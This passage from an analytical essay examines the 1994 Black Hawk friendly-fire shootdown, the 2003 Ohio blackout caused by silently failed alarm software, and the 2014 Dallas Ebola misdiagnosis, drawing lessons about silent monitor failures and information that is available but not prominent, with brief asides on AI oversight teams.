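Accounts differ on who gave the second reply. Leveson and colleagues' paper and the text of Leveson's book attribute it to the en route controller. The accident board's timeline, reprinted in the book, attributes both replies to the no-fly-zone controller. GAO has no call-by-call log, but it confirms that the fighters reported unknown contacts twice, and it describes the exchange about the intercept as one between the pilots and the no-fly-zone controller. The timeline is therefore probably right. If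 so, the man answering the pilots had never been in charge of the helicopters. The en route controller had been in charge of them and had been tracking them a quarter of an hour earlier, but he was meanwhile putting an "unknown, pending, unevaluated" symbol on their radar returns.

The fighters and the radar aircraft were also getting different responses from the helicopters' transponders. The F-15 pilots queried them several times and got no lasting friendly response, though the lead pilot did get a friendly response to one secure type of query. He reported it that day as positive, without qualification, but nine days later he told the board that it had lasted about a second and that he had thought it was an anomaly. The board's president blamed the Black Hawks' use of code 42 for the failure of another type of query. GAO rejects this because, on some of the settings the pilots described,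 their equipment should have shown a reply whatever the code. Nobody has established why that query failed.

The radar aircraft, however, was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters. The replies were intermittent from about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over the next three minutes and were then continuous for two. The fighters and helicopters could be told apart on the screens until the last two minutes, when they were too close together. The H had reappeared on the senior director's screen between the pilots' two calls.

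So for about five minutes, one instrument indicated that the helicopters were friendly and another did not. Flight 294 had a comparator to check for such a disagreement. Here a person would have had to compare the pilots' reports with the crew's screens, and the board's president found no evidence that any of the controllers recognised what the screens showed.

The pilots flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye. The lead pilot passed about 1,000 feet to one side at over 500 miles an hour and looked for three or four seconds. Extra fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' sides made them resemble the Hind, a Russian-built helicopter that Iraq flew with weapons mounted on its sides. When the board restaged the pass, its test pilots could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each one.

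The lead pilot called "Tally two Hinds" and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". The board thought the lead pilot had reasonably taken this as confirmation, but the wingman said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The officer who investigated the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, so the order of these calls remains in dispute. The missiles hit at about 10:30.

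Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, reconstruct why the pilots were so sure. The pilots knew that a Black Hawk flight was possible that day. But the rules prohibited anyone from entering the zone before the fighters had searched it, and nobody had told the pilots that the Army's helicopters were exempt for their frequent trips to Zakhu. They took "negative words" to mean that no friendly aircraft were in the area, and "Clean there" and the failed transponder queries strengthened that belief.

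Most of this evidence consisted of things the pilots had not heard or seen. The lack of a warning is good evidence only if the people who could give one have the information and think it their job to pass it on. At the time of the second radio call, the position was roughly this:

| Person | Had | Believed or lacked |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller | The helicopters' departure call | Thought they were near the border |
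| No-fly-zone controller | The fighters' reports and returns at the same spot | Had never taken over the helicopters |
| Surveillance officer | The knowledge that the helicopters had faded from radar | Had no answer to the arrow |
| Senior director | The H, back on his screen | Had assumed that they had landed |
| Command officer | The radio traffic about the intercept | Expected the pilots to ask before attacking |
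| Black Hawk pilots | Their own identity and position | Were on another radio frequency and heard none of it |

### Why the helicopters had no controller inside the zone

When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the en route controller was supposed to hand it over to the no-fly-zone controller, but he did not hand over the Black Hawks. Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains this partly by a broken computer terminal. The two controllers normally sat side by side, but in Snook's account the failed terminal separated them that day and made it harder for them to talk. The book attributes the accident to more than one cause and gives separate accounts of the individuals, groups and organisations involved.

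Leveson and colleagues object that the en route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when his colleague was in the next seat. The helicopters usually stayed close to the border and soon left again, so two handovers per trip probably seemed a waste of effort. The crews also had no written guidance on helicopters. Leveson and colleagues grant that controllers sitting side by side may exchange more information informally, but they see no guarantee that these two would have.

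The objection seems right about the formal handover, but it is weaker against the possibility that the two men would have overheard each other. If the no-fly-zone controller had repeated "low and slow" aloud, the en route controller beside him might have thought of his own helicopters. But the en route controller did look at their returns and labelled them unknown, so he needed more than a nearby colleague to make the connection. A working terminal might have somewhat improved the odds that he would make it.

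Leveson and colleagues describe the habit of not handing over as one that appeared safe until the helicopters went deeper into the zone than usual. But Leveson notes in a later book that the Black Hawks had often flown that far in the preceding three years, so the habit had probably been dangerous for a long time without causing an accident. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite from another book on the accident, helicopter pilots had already complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had asked for radios that could reach the fighters. The pilots did not get these radios until after the shootdown.

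The crew was also unclear about who had to identify unknown aircraft. The surveillance section said afterwards that it was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, which would have excluded the whole no-fly zone. The controllers thought surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft anywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers, but during the intercept each group could assume that the other was dealing with the contact. The board's president also found that the controllers and the command officer shared the mistaken view that the Army's helicopters were not really part of the air operation.

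### The schedule that reached one squadron

The pilots had received different information before they took off. Every squadron got a daily flight schedule, but it listed "as required" instead of times for the Black Hawks. The Army planned its helicopter trips at short notice, its daily updates came too late for the next day's schedule, and there was no procedure for sending them to the Air Force's planners. The person who had coordinated the two services left in a 1991 reorganisation, and nobody took over the work. In practice, other pilots found out where the helicopters were only if the radar crew heard it by radio and passed it on.

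The F-16 pilots were an exception. Their squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedule, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a Black Hawk. F-15s normally stayed high, and their squadron's leader made no such effort. It was reasonable to judge the schedule irrelevant to routine F-15 flights, but F-15 pilots also had to intercept unknown aircraft, and then they might need to know about a helicopter at 200 feet.

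The operation's US commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, was an active F-16 pilot. He saw the helicopter schedule at the F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had it. He also often flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks, and from there the radar crew seemed to him to be tracking them properly. He did not learn that some squadrons lacked the schedule, even though he flew with his own units, as it would seem a commander should.

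GAO adds that Pilkington knew he had too little insight into the F-15 pilots. Nobody on his staff flew F-15s, and when he asked, several times, for an experienced F-15 pilot, a superior told him that none could be spared. He was worried about supervision and discipline, and apparently did not suspect that the pilots' schedules differed. He could have found out by asking one of the pilots to show him the day's paperwork.

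### Displays, responsibility, training and haste

The displays explain the crew's first reply better than its second. At 10:22 the radar showed nothing at the spot the pilot had named, and the crew had just deleted the only reminder that there were helicopters in the zone. A lasting "last seen" symbol might well have changed "Clean there" into a warning. By the second reply, the crew had the friendly transponder replies and the H on its screens, but nobody spoke up. A better display would have given the crew more chances to notice the helicopters, but the crew had already missed several.

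Unclear responsibility probably did more to keep the crew silent. The en route controller knew about the helicopters but was not talking to the fighters, the no-fly-zone controller was talking to the fighters but was not handling the helicopters, and the surveillance section considered the whole area someone else's responsibility. The senior director's job was to coordinate them, and his screen showed the H and, for a minute, the arrow.

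The crew was also badly prepared. It was their first day working together. They had done only one of the two simulator sessions required before deployment, with some members absent, and the simulation's list of friendly aircraft left out Black Hawks. The crew's commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. As a safeguard, the operation sent experienced staff along on a new crew's first flight, but one of these experts was taking a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read a book and took a nap. The effects of poor training and unclear responsibility are hard to separate, since an experienced crew might have learned to compensate for the unclear rules.

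The fighter pilots' haste left less time for anyone to correct the mistake. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to the command officer, and his superiors had repeated this rule about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored his colleague's order to break off an intercept. The pilots did not call him. He heard the intercept on the radio and wondered whether it was an Iraqi trap, but did not think they were about to fire. Officials told GAO that there was no need to hurry. By one estimate, the fighters could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. Pilkington suspected rivalry, because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill. The lead pilot said that he kept his pass short because he feared ground fire and the mountains. That may explain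 the short pass, but it hardly explains why there was no second pass or call to the command officer.

GAO thinks it is difficult to predict whether such a call would have changed the outcome. The crew had heard two reports of an unknown contact without intervening, so a third might not have helped. A direct question about friendly helicopters would have been more likely to help, because the en route controller knew two were in the zone and would have had a reason to think of them.

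The commanders began making corrections within a day. They put helicopter times on the daily schedule and defined the radar crew's duties more closely. They had the Black Hawks fitted with radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. By October the Air Force had recertified every AWACS crew.

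## The 2003 blackout and the operators who did not know their alarms had failed

Unlike the radar crew over Iraq, the operators in a power company's control room in Ohio were relying on equipment that had failed. Their alarm software stopped working at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, with no indication that it had. For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that their grid was in order, while other companies and power stations phoned with evidence that it was not. By 16:13, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity.

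The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, in April 2004. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's voluntary standards, published its own technical account, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, that July. Both draw on recordings of the control rooms' telephone calls, which make it fairly clear who told whom what, but less clear what people noticed and did not mention.

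### The control room and its neighbours

FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. Its computers collected measurements from substations and power stations and could display them on many screens. Operators could not watch all of these at once, so they depended on alarm software that alerted them when a switch changed position or a reading left its safe range. In effect, the software was a filter that showed them only what had gone wrong. Many control rooms also had a map board, a wall diagram of all the major lines and plants, but FirstEnergy's did not.

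Under the industry's rules, a grid must always be able to survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, the operators have 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one. Two programs help them check this. A state estimator computes the voltages and power flows throughout the grid from the available measurements and a mathematical model. A contingency analysis then uses these results to simulate the loss of each line or generator in turn and lists what would overload. If the model includes a line that is actually out of service, the computed flows will not match the measured ones, and the estimator may fail to reach a usable answer.

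FirstEnergy had both programs, but the automatic contingency analysis had caused problems since 1995. Staff therefore ran it by hand when they thought they needed it, and nobody consulted it that afternoon.

Regional coordinators oversaw the utilities and were supposed to keep a wider view. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility just south of FirstEnergy, had a different coordinator, PJM. Several lines connected the two utilities, and each monitored the switches at its own end.

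### How the alarms stopped

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how GE, which made the software, found the fault about eight weeks later. Two processes had written to the same piece of data at the same moment, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. Customers had run the software for more than three million hours without encountering the bug, and GE's engineers had to slow the program down to reproduce it.

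The alarm program was still running, but it never finished processing the alarm it was working on, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to AEP and MISO. FirstEnergy's operators could have called up the same measurements screen by screen, but they had no reason to unless they knew the alarms had stopped.

The failure then spread to other computers, and each of these later failures sent an automatic page to the company's computer support engineers.

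| Time | Event | Support engineers | Control-room operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Get no page | Get no warning |
| 14:20 to 14:25 | Some remote consoles in substations fail | Get pages about the consoles | Hear from callers about failed remote connections |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup | Get a page about the server | Hear nothing |
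| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Get another page and start work on the servers | Hear nothing, though their screens probably slow down |
| 15:08 | The engineers restart the main server | Believe that everything works again | Still get no alarms |
| 15:42 | An operator reports that nothing is updating | Learn that the alarms are not working | At least one suspects the computers |

The engineers knew early on that computers were failing, but they did not know that the alarms had stopped working. According to NERC, even at 14:54 they understood only that everything on the failed server had stopped, not that the alarm program had stalled 40 minutes earlier. Investigators in both inquiries think the engineers should have inferred the loss of alarms while both servers were down. FirstEnergy said the engineers did not know until 15:42. Investigators found no sign that the engineers told the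 operators anything when they began work or when they finished, and the company had no procedure requiring them to.

The restart at 15:08 falsely reassured the engineers. The start-up checks confirmed that every expected process was running, including the alarm program, which was stuck in a loop. The engineers could have found the fault by asking an operator whether any alarms were coming in.

The operators had clues of their own. At 14:32 the scheduling staff remarked that some totals were not updating. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. The pens on several paper charts drew straight lines because the computer behind them had frozen on its last reading. Somebody mentioned "flatlining" in a recorded call at 15:01, but the task force found no indication that any operator reported the charts. One operator's log records the loss of alarms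 at 14:14, but NERC thinks the operator wrote this entry afterwards. Neither investigation found evidence that anyone discussed the problem with colleagues before 15:42.

The lack of alarms was the best clue that the alarm system had failed. NERC estimates that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in an hour and a half. If the usual number was forty, arriving independently and at a steady rate, the chance of getting none in fifteen minutes would be about 1 in 800. Real alarms come in clusters, so a sensible limit might be longer, but even a simple timer could have warned operators of a possible failure by about 14:30, more than half an hour before the first major line went out for good. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, suggested to The Register that people should be suspicious of a system that behaves "abnormally well". FirstEnergy's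 staff had particular reason to be suspicious because the alarms had failed before.

### The calls that did not match the screens

At 14:27 the Star-South Canton line between FirstEnergy and AEP touched a tree, switched off and came back on automatically. AEP got an alarm and telephoned FirstEnergy five minutes later. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing at that end of the line. Since the line was back in service, its current status on the screens presumably looked normal. The lack of any record of the interruption was evidence about FirstEnergy's alarms more than about the line. FirstEnergy's operators discussed the call at 14:51 and were concerned that they had seen no sign of the event, but they took it no further.

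At 15:05 a second line, Harding-Chamberlin, hit a tree and stayed off. From then on, FirstEnergy's grid could not safely withstand another serious loss. AEP called again at 15:19, this time with confirmation from the site that Star-South Canton had switched off earlier. FirstEnergy's operator repeated that there were no alarms and so no problem to see. A minute later AEP's staff, misled by FirstEnergy's failed alarms, dismissed the evidence from their own working fault recorder as a "fluke" and went looking for a problem in their own equipment.

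A third line, Hanna-Juniper, hit a tree at 15:32. Within a few minutes a power station, a dispatcher and another FirstEnergy control centre had called about disturbances, and the operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported that its readings were "still bouncing around pretty good". FirstEnergy's operators began to accept that something was wrong somewhere. At 15:41 one of them guessed that it was "somebody else's problem", adding "but I'm not showing anything". Seconds later the Star-South Canton line tripped for the last time.

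At 15:42 the operator at the western desk finally told the support engineers that people were reporting failed lines and that nothing seemed to be updating. Nothing indicates that the operator told the others in the control room at that moment. In a transcript quoted by CBS News, a FirstEnergy technician told MISO, "We have no clue. Our computer is giving us fits too." The MISO official complained of having called ten minutes earlier and assumed that FirstEnergy was working out what had happened.

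Some of the callers were also wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw the contact that brought down Hanna-Juniper but reported it as a different line nearby. An operator checked that line and found that it was carrying power. So it was reasonable to compare reports with the screens, but the operators mistakenly treated the absence of an alarm as if it were a reading. They checked every report against the same failed alarm program, and each report on its own could look like a local oddity or a caller's error. Several independent reports in a row should have made them doubt the alarm system, since all of the reports contradicted it.

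Information was also divided among the operators. The operator responsible for voltages, who had been asking power stations for help since 13:13, sat across the hall from the operators responsible for the lines. They kept separate handwritten logs and had no set procedure for briefing the next shift. The task force calls this lack of sharing the most critical factor in the delay in putting the clues together. NERC agrees that it added to the confusion but does not count it among the causes, because NERC thinks better communication between the operators would not have prevented the blackout. The two judgements are compatible, since the operators could have recognised the emergency sooner and still had no quick way to end it.

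Even after AEP convinced FirstEnergy at 15:45 that Star-South Canton was out, the companies still understood the state of the grid differently. At 15:56 PJM called to say that another line, Sammis-Star, was overloaded beyond its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Its operators used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of the power a line carries) for that line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have exceeded PJM's limit but not FirstEnergy's. FirstEnergy's staff still suspected that the trouble had started at AEP.

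### The estimator that nobody had switched back on

MISO was receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy's grid all afternoon and should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but MISO's main tool was out of use for most of that time.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error because it had the wrong status for a line in Indiana. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the status and got a good result at 13:00. The analyst then forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch, and nobody noticed it was off until about 14:40.

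By then the estimator had a new problem. A line in southern Ohio, Stuart-Atlanta, had hit a tree at 14:02. It belonged to a utility in PJM's region, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. At 15:09 a MISO engineer told an operator that this line seemed to be causing the trouble. The operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service, and the engineer spent the next twenty minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption. At about 15:30 the operator called PJM and learned that the line was out. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost the Star-South Canton line for good. Both programs were running automatically again at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread beyond Ohio.

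The Stuart-Atlanta outage had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy and mattered only because it stopped MISO's estimator from working. The engineer had good evidence that the line's status was wrong, since the measured flows did not fit the model, but deferred to a colleague who was mistaken. PJM already had the correct status, and it took one telephone call to get it.

MISO's staff had looked for the outage in a shared industry database and found no entry. But the line's owner had 24 hours to post one, so a missing entry did not mean the line was working. A second MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, relied on the same database. NERC calculates that with correct data, this tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload another line. Hanna-Juniper failed 22 minutes later.

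MISO also received a signal when Harding-Chamberlin went off, but its screens presented this as a change in certain switches. An operator had to look up which line the switches belonged to, and nobody did. MISO discovered the outage that evening, when its staff read through the log. The data had reached the right organisation in a form that hid what they meant. (MISO regarded its estimator and contingency analysis as still under development in August 2003, which explains some of the gaps but left FirstEnergy without the backup it was supposed to have.)

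### A failed tool and a quiet grid

At FirstEnergy, the engineers could see that servers had failed, but it was not their job to watch the grid. The operators watched the grid mostly through alarms, and only the engineers could check whether the alarms were working. Between 14:54 and 15:08, the engineers knew that the servers that produced the alarms were down, and the operators could have told them that no alarm had arrived for 40 minutes. Together, the two groups had enough information to conclude that the lack of alarms was not evidence that the grid was normal.

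A tool that reports only problems shows the same thing when all is well as when it is broken. On flight 294 the comparator's label disappeared for a different reason, but its absence could be misread in the same way. The usual remedy is for the tool to send a regular signal, perhaps every minute, and for a light to turn red if the signal doesn't arrive. This would have caught many faults but might have missed this one, because another part of the software could have kept sending the signal while the alarm program looped. A more reliable check would send a harmless test event through the whole chain, from a substation to the operator's screen, to see whether an alarm appears.

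The result also has to reach the people who rely on the tool. FirstEnergy's automatic pages worked as designed and went to the engineers, who could repair a server. But the operators needed to know just as urgently, because they had to change how they worked until the repair was finished. They could have gone through their screens by hand, asked neighbours to watch their lines and taken callers more seriously. An AI oversight team would be in the same position if its monitor stopped and only its engineers could see that it had.

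### What else caused the blackout

Trees touching FirstEnergy's power lines did more direct damage than its software. The Harding-Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, Hanna-Juniper 88%, and Star-South Canton 93% of its emergency rating, so all three should have stayed in service. FirstEnergy cleared the ground under its lines every five years, which was normal for the industry, but the task force concluded that this was not good enough. The company did not understand how close the Cleveland and Akron area was to a voltage collapse, and its operators had never trained for a major emergency on a simulator.

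As each large line failed, its power moved to the remaining lines and to a network of smaller ones, sixteen of which failed in half an hour. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line switched off under the strain. After that, no human could have reacted in time. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The task force's simulations suggest that FirstEnergy could have stopped it from spreading by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed. That was more than a fifth of the area's consumption, and FirstEnergy had given its operators no means of cutting so much within minutes. Switching the failed lines back on probably would not have worked either, because trees were still in the way.

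If the engineers had tested the alarms at 15:08, the operators could have found the first lost line almost an hour before Sammis-Star failed, while the grid still needed much less relief. They could also have warned MISO and AEP that they were working without alarms. Knowing that the alarms had failed was probably necessary to prevent the blackout, but FirstEnergy would also have needed a workable plan for cutting demand.

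### What the investigators recommended

NERC's list of reasons why the operators did not know their alarms had failed begins with the lack of any system to detect an alarm failure, followed by the engineers' failure to tell them and the incomplete test after the restart. NERC required FirstEnergy to write a procedure by 30 June 2004 for how support staff and operators should work together, including how to announce the loss of a critical function and how to test that function after a repair. FirstEnergy also had to run a contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes and give its operators an overview display of the whole grid. MISO had to provide alarms that directly identified critical line failures.

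GE sent a fix for the bug to more than 100 utilities. FirstEnergy installed it and brought forward its plans to replace the whole system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. The fix was necessary, but it removed only one way for the alarms to fail. The new procedure would help with undiscovered faults, provided somebody noticed them when they occurred.

The task force recommended training operators and computer staff together with their supervisors to recognise when automated systems behave abnormally. It wanted computer staff to understand in detail what information operators need. It also asked for common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions, because the organisations involved had not agreed on whether they were in an emergency. The industry's standards were voluntary at the time. Bhatt and Myrda note in *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast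 Blackout* that they became mandatory and enforceable in June 2007.

Another recommendation was to set up standing hotlines connecting all parties in an emergency, in place of calls between two people at a time. On 14 August, AEP, PJM, MISO and the Perry plant each had to persuade FirstEnergy separately. On a shared line, they would have heard one another's reports, and FirstEnergy's operators would have had to explain why only their own screens showed no alarms.

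## The 2014 Dallas Ebola case and a travel history the doctor did not act on

In September 2014, the electronic health record at Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas was working, unlike the software that the control-room operators in Ohio depended on. A nurse had entered that Thomas Eric Duncan, a patient with a fever, had recently been in Africa, and West Africa was in the middle of an Ebola epidemic. The emergency doctor could have opened the entry but did not see it, and he sent Duncan home with antibiotics. Duncan came back by ambulance three days after his first visit and became the first person diagnosed with Ebola in the United States.

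Nurses and doctors used the same record but normally worked through different sequences of screens, called workflows. The hospital, the company that supplied the record and an independent panel disagreed about what appeared in the doctor's workflow.

### Two visits to the emergency department

Duncan arrived at 22:30 on 25 September with a temperature of 100.1°F (37.8°C), abdominal pain and a headache. He had come from Liberia five days earlier, according to *Errata*, a correction by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to its report on the Dallas cases. A nurse asked whether he had been outside the United States in the past four weeks. Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital Dallas (2014) reported a week later that he answered that he had been in Africa but had not been around anyone ill.

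The doctor, Joseph Howard Meier, instead asked where Duncan lived, and Duncan gave his local address, as the hospital group's chief clinical officer, Daniel Varga, explained in GBH's *Dallas Hospital Chief Shares Lessons Learned In Battle With Ebola* (2014). Meier's notes describe a local resident. Both of Duncan's answers were true, so even someone who compared the two sets of notes might not have seen a contradiction.

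The tests took about four hours. *Case Presentation*, a review by Lyon, a doctor who later sat on the independent panel, lists normal scans but low counts of white blood cells and platelets. Duncan's temperature rose to 103°F (39.4°C) even though he had taken medicine to lower it, and his pulse rose from 90 to 104. Meier diagnosed an infection of the sinuses and upper airways.

When the ambulance brought Duncan back on 28 September, he was vomiting heavily and had diarrhoea. The crew told the hospital he was from Liberia, and staff put him in an isolation room on arrival. He died on 8 October. Two nurses caught the virus while treating him during the second visit, and both recovered. None of the people he might have infected between the visits developed Ebola.

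The hospital had been preparing for such a patient. In *Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga* (2014), Varga told Congress that the CDC had sent out an advisory on 28 July asking doctors to consider Ebola in anyone with a fever who had recently travelled to an affected country. The hospital group forwarded it to the heads of its emergency departments and put up signs. On 1 August an email reminded hospital leaders that the emergency record included a travel question for every patient. The nurse asked Duncan the question, but his answer did not reach the person deciding whether to send him home.

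### Three accounts of the same record

The hospital first said publicly that the nurse's information "was not fully communicated" to the rest of the team, according to the Dallas Observer's *Presby Would Like the Media to Please Stop Rehashing Its Ebola Crisis*. On 2 October 2014, it instead blamed a flaw in how the nursing and physician parts of the electronic health record interacted. In a statement quoted in Health Data Management's *Texas Health Resources Does a Turnaround on EHR Flaw*, the hospital said the travel history was in the nursing workflow and "would not automatically appear" in the doctor's.

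The next day the hospital withdrew this statement and said that the travel history had been available to the whole care team, "including within the physician's workflow", and that there had been no flaw. It did not explain why its account had changed.

Epic, which supplied the electronic record, also denied that its software was at fault. In Health Data Management's *Epic Defends Integrity of EHR System at Texas Hospital*, its president, Carl Dvorak, said the travel history was "obviously" on the opening screen of the doctor's workflow. In his view, the nurse had not known what the answer meant, and the doctor had missed it. Meier later wrote to *The Dallas Morning News* that travel information "was not easily visible in my standard workflow".

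The third account came in September 2015 from a panel of five outside experts. The hospital group appointed the experts, who received only their travel costs, according to KUT's *Independent Review Says Texas Health Presbyterian Was Not Prepared For Ebola* (2015). The panel found that all clinical staff in the emergency department could open the travel history. But to find it, a doctor would have had to look beyond the standard assessment screen, in the flu-screening part of the nurse's documentation, according to the report as quoted in Monegain's *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR*. The record raised no automatic alert, and the nurse did not tell the doctor in person.

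The panel's description is consistent with both hospital statements. The doctor could reach the travel history from his workflow, as the hospital said on 3 October, but it did not appear there automatically, as the hospital had said on 2 October. The panel's description is hard to reconcile with Dvorak's claim about the opening screen. The hospital's repair also counts against that claim. By 2 October the hospital had moved the travel history to a part of the record shared by both workflows, which would have had little point if doctors already saw it when they opened the chart. Everyone involved had an interest in the answer, including Meier, whose competence was in question, but the panel's version fits the most evidence.

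### Available to the doctor but not prominent

Duncan's travel history was available to Meier but not prominent. Information is available to a role if people in that role have permission to open it and can reach it. It is prominent in their view if they will come across it during normal work, even if they don't suspect it is there.

The travel question was in the nursing workflow because it was part of a process that let nurses give flu vaccinations under a doctor's standing order, without asking a doctor each time. The doctor didn't need to see the answer for that purpose. In August the hospital began to rely on the same question to identify possible Ebola patients, so the doctor now needed the answer, but the question stayed in the nursing workflow. Similarly, the F-15 squadron over Iraq had lacked the helicopter schedule because someone had judged the schedule's relevance by the squadron's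 routine work.

A more prominent entry would probably have helped, though it might not have been enough. CBS News' *Dallas doctor explains why he sent Ebola patient home* reports that Meier said he would have called the CDC and started an evaluation for Ebola if he had known Duncan was from Liberia. But the hospital recorded only "Africa", although Duncan's sister and fiancée say he told staff he was from Liberia. Meier would have had to ask which country. The nurse had the same answer and apparently did not think of Ebola. The panel found that the department had not completed its Ebola training and that Meier had not considered travel an important question for these symptoms.

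The staff also did not act on another, prominent warning. The hospital used a score that counts how many of four signs of a serious inflammatory reaction a patient has, such as fever and a fast pulse. During his visit, Duncan's score rose from 0 to 3, which the hospital classed as high risk. The alert appeared on an electronic board that the whole care team could see. Neither Meier nor the others involved in the discharge acknowledged it, and the nurse who noticed the increase did not mention it to them. The panel suspected that staff were unfamiliar with the board and the score. People may also assume that a warning addressed to the whole team is for somebody else.

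### Why routine checks would have passed

If an auditor had checked on 26 September whether the record was giving staff the information they needed, the usual technical checks would have found nothing wrong.

| Check | Question it answers | Result for the travel history |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Did the nurse fill in the field? | Yes |
| Permission | May the emergency doctor open it? | Yes |
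| Access log | Did anyone open the chart who shouldn't have? | Presumably not |
| Walk-through of the doctor's screens | Does it appear in the doctor's normal work? | No, by the panel's account |

An access log records who opened a patient's chart, when, from where and what they did there, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains. Hospitals introduced such logs mainly to protect privacy, so reviewers look for people who saw more than they should have. If a doctor never opens a page, the log has no entry for it. An auditor could search for the missing entry, but only after deciding that this doctor should have opened this page for this patient, and anyone who knew that on the night could have told Meier directly.

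A log of page views can also overstate what a person noticed. If the travel history had been at the bottom of a long page that Meier did open, the log would have listed the page as viewed even if he had missed the history. Something like this may have happened with the fever. Meier said the reading of 103°F "appears in the chart, but I did not see it". An oversight team has the same problem if it counts page views to find out whether its members have seen a warning.

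### How often doctors read nurses' notes

Logs are more informative when combined across thousands of patients. Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues (2011), in *Use of electronic clinical documentation*, combined them at one urban teaching hospital. They found that nobody but the writer ever opened 38% of nurses' notes, 16% of senior doctors' notes and 8% of notes by residents, who are doctors in training.

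Doctors were particularly unlikely to read nurses' notes. Patient Safety Solutions' *An EMR Feature Detrimental to Teamwork and Patient Safety* (2011), a commentary on the full paper, reports that senior doctors and residents read fewer than 20% of them. *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* cites a figure of 16%. If the 16% rate applied in Dallas, a safeguard that relied on a doctor opening a nurse's note would fail about five times in six.

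Nurses seem to make more use of doctors' notes. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) studied the daily notes that doctors wrote at two teaching hospitals in Seattle. In a sample of 250 notes, staff outside the patient's team of doctors opened each note about 16 times on average. Nurses said they used the notes to understand the plan for the day and to talk to families. The two studies measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that written information passes more easily from doctors to nurses than from nurses to doctors.

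Doctors may also read little of what other doctors write. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, used logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The eye doctors opened a median of one note per visit, and on average less than 3% of the notes available. *Call me Dr Ishmael* estimates that clinicians in an emergency department have a few minutes at most to review a patient's earlier notes.

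All of these studies are observational, and none covers an emergency visit like Duncan's. They measure how often notes are opened but not what nurses and doctors tell each other. They also can't show how many unread notes would have changed a patient's treatment. Still, they make it very likely that Meier's failure to open the nurse's entry was ordinary behaviour, even though the patient was unusual. The hospital was relying on doctors to read nurses' notes, which they seldom do.

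One possible remedy is to stop separating notes by profession. Patient Safety Solutions recalls that many hospitals had mixed nurses' and doctors' notes in their paper charts, and that electronic records often separated them again. Some doctors may not know they can change this default. Sittig and Singh (2015), in *Time To Implement IOM Health IT Recommendations For Improving Diagnosis*, point out that the US veterans' hospitals use a record that does not divide notes into nursing and physician workflows. Patient Safety Solutions thinks doctors are more likely to read nurses' notes when the two are mixed, but concedes that nobody knows how often anyone read the paper ones.

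Mixing gives everyone more to read. The notes in Seattle averaged 886 words, and in a typical one about two-thirds of the text matched the previous day's note. Readers also wanted different things from the notes. The nurses and other staff who read them would have deleted the laboratory and X-ray sections and wanted more on where the patient would go after the hospital. A role-filtered view is a reasonable response, provided it still shows everyone the few facts that any role might need.

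### Relying on the record to pass on the message

According to Health Data Management's *EHR Challenges at Texas Hospital Led to 2014 Ebola Misdiagnosis*, the record in Dallas prompted the nurse to tell the doctor about the travel history in person. The panel said the nurse did not do so because the information was already in the record. Meier, however, wrote that nurses typically tell doctors important information verbally, and added that travel history is rarely important medically.

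The nurse apparently expected the doctor to read the record, while the doctor expected the nurse to thim about anything important in it. Either habit would have been fairly safe without the other. Because nobody mentioned travel, Meier could assume there was nothing to mention, much as the F-15 pilots had taken the radar crew's silence to mean that no friendly aircraft were nearby.

The panel called this an "over-reliance on the electronic health record for communication". Varga agreed that the hospital needed a system that relied less on the technology and encouraged staff to speak up, as crew resource management (CRM) also aims to do. But the nurse apparently did not know that the answer was important, so a fixed routine would have been more useful than encouragement, as on flight 294. The prompt was meant to create such a routine, but it evidently had not become a habit.

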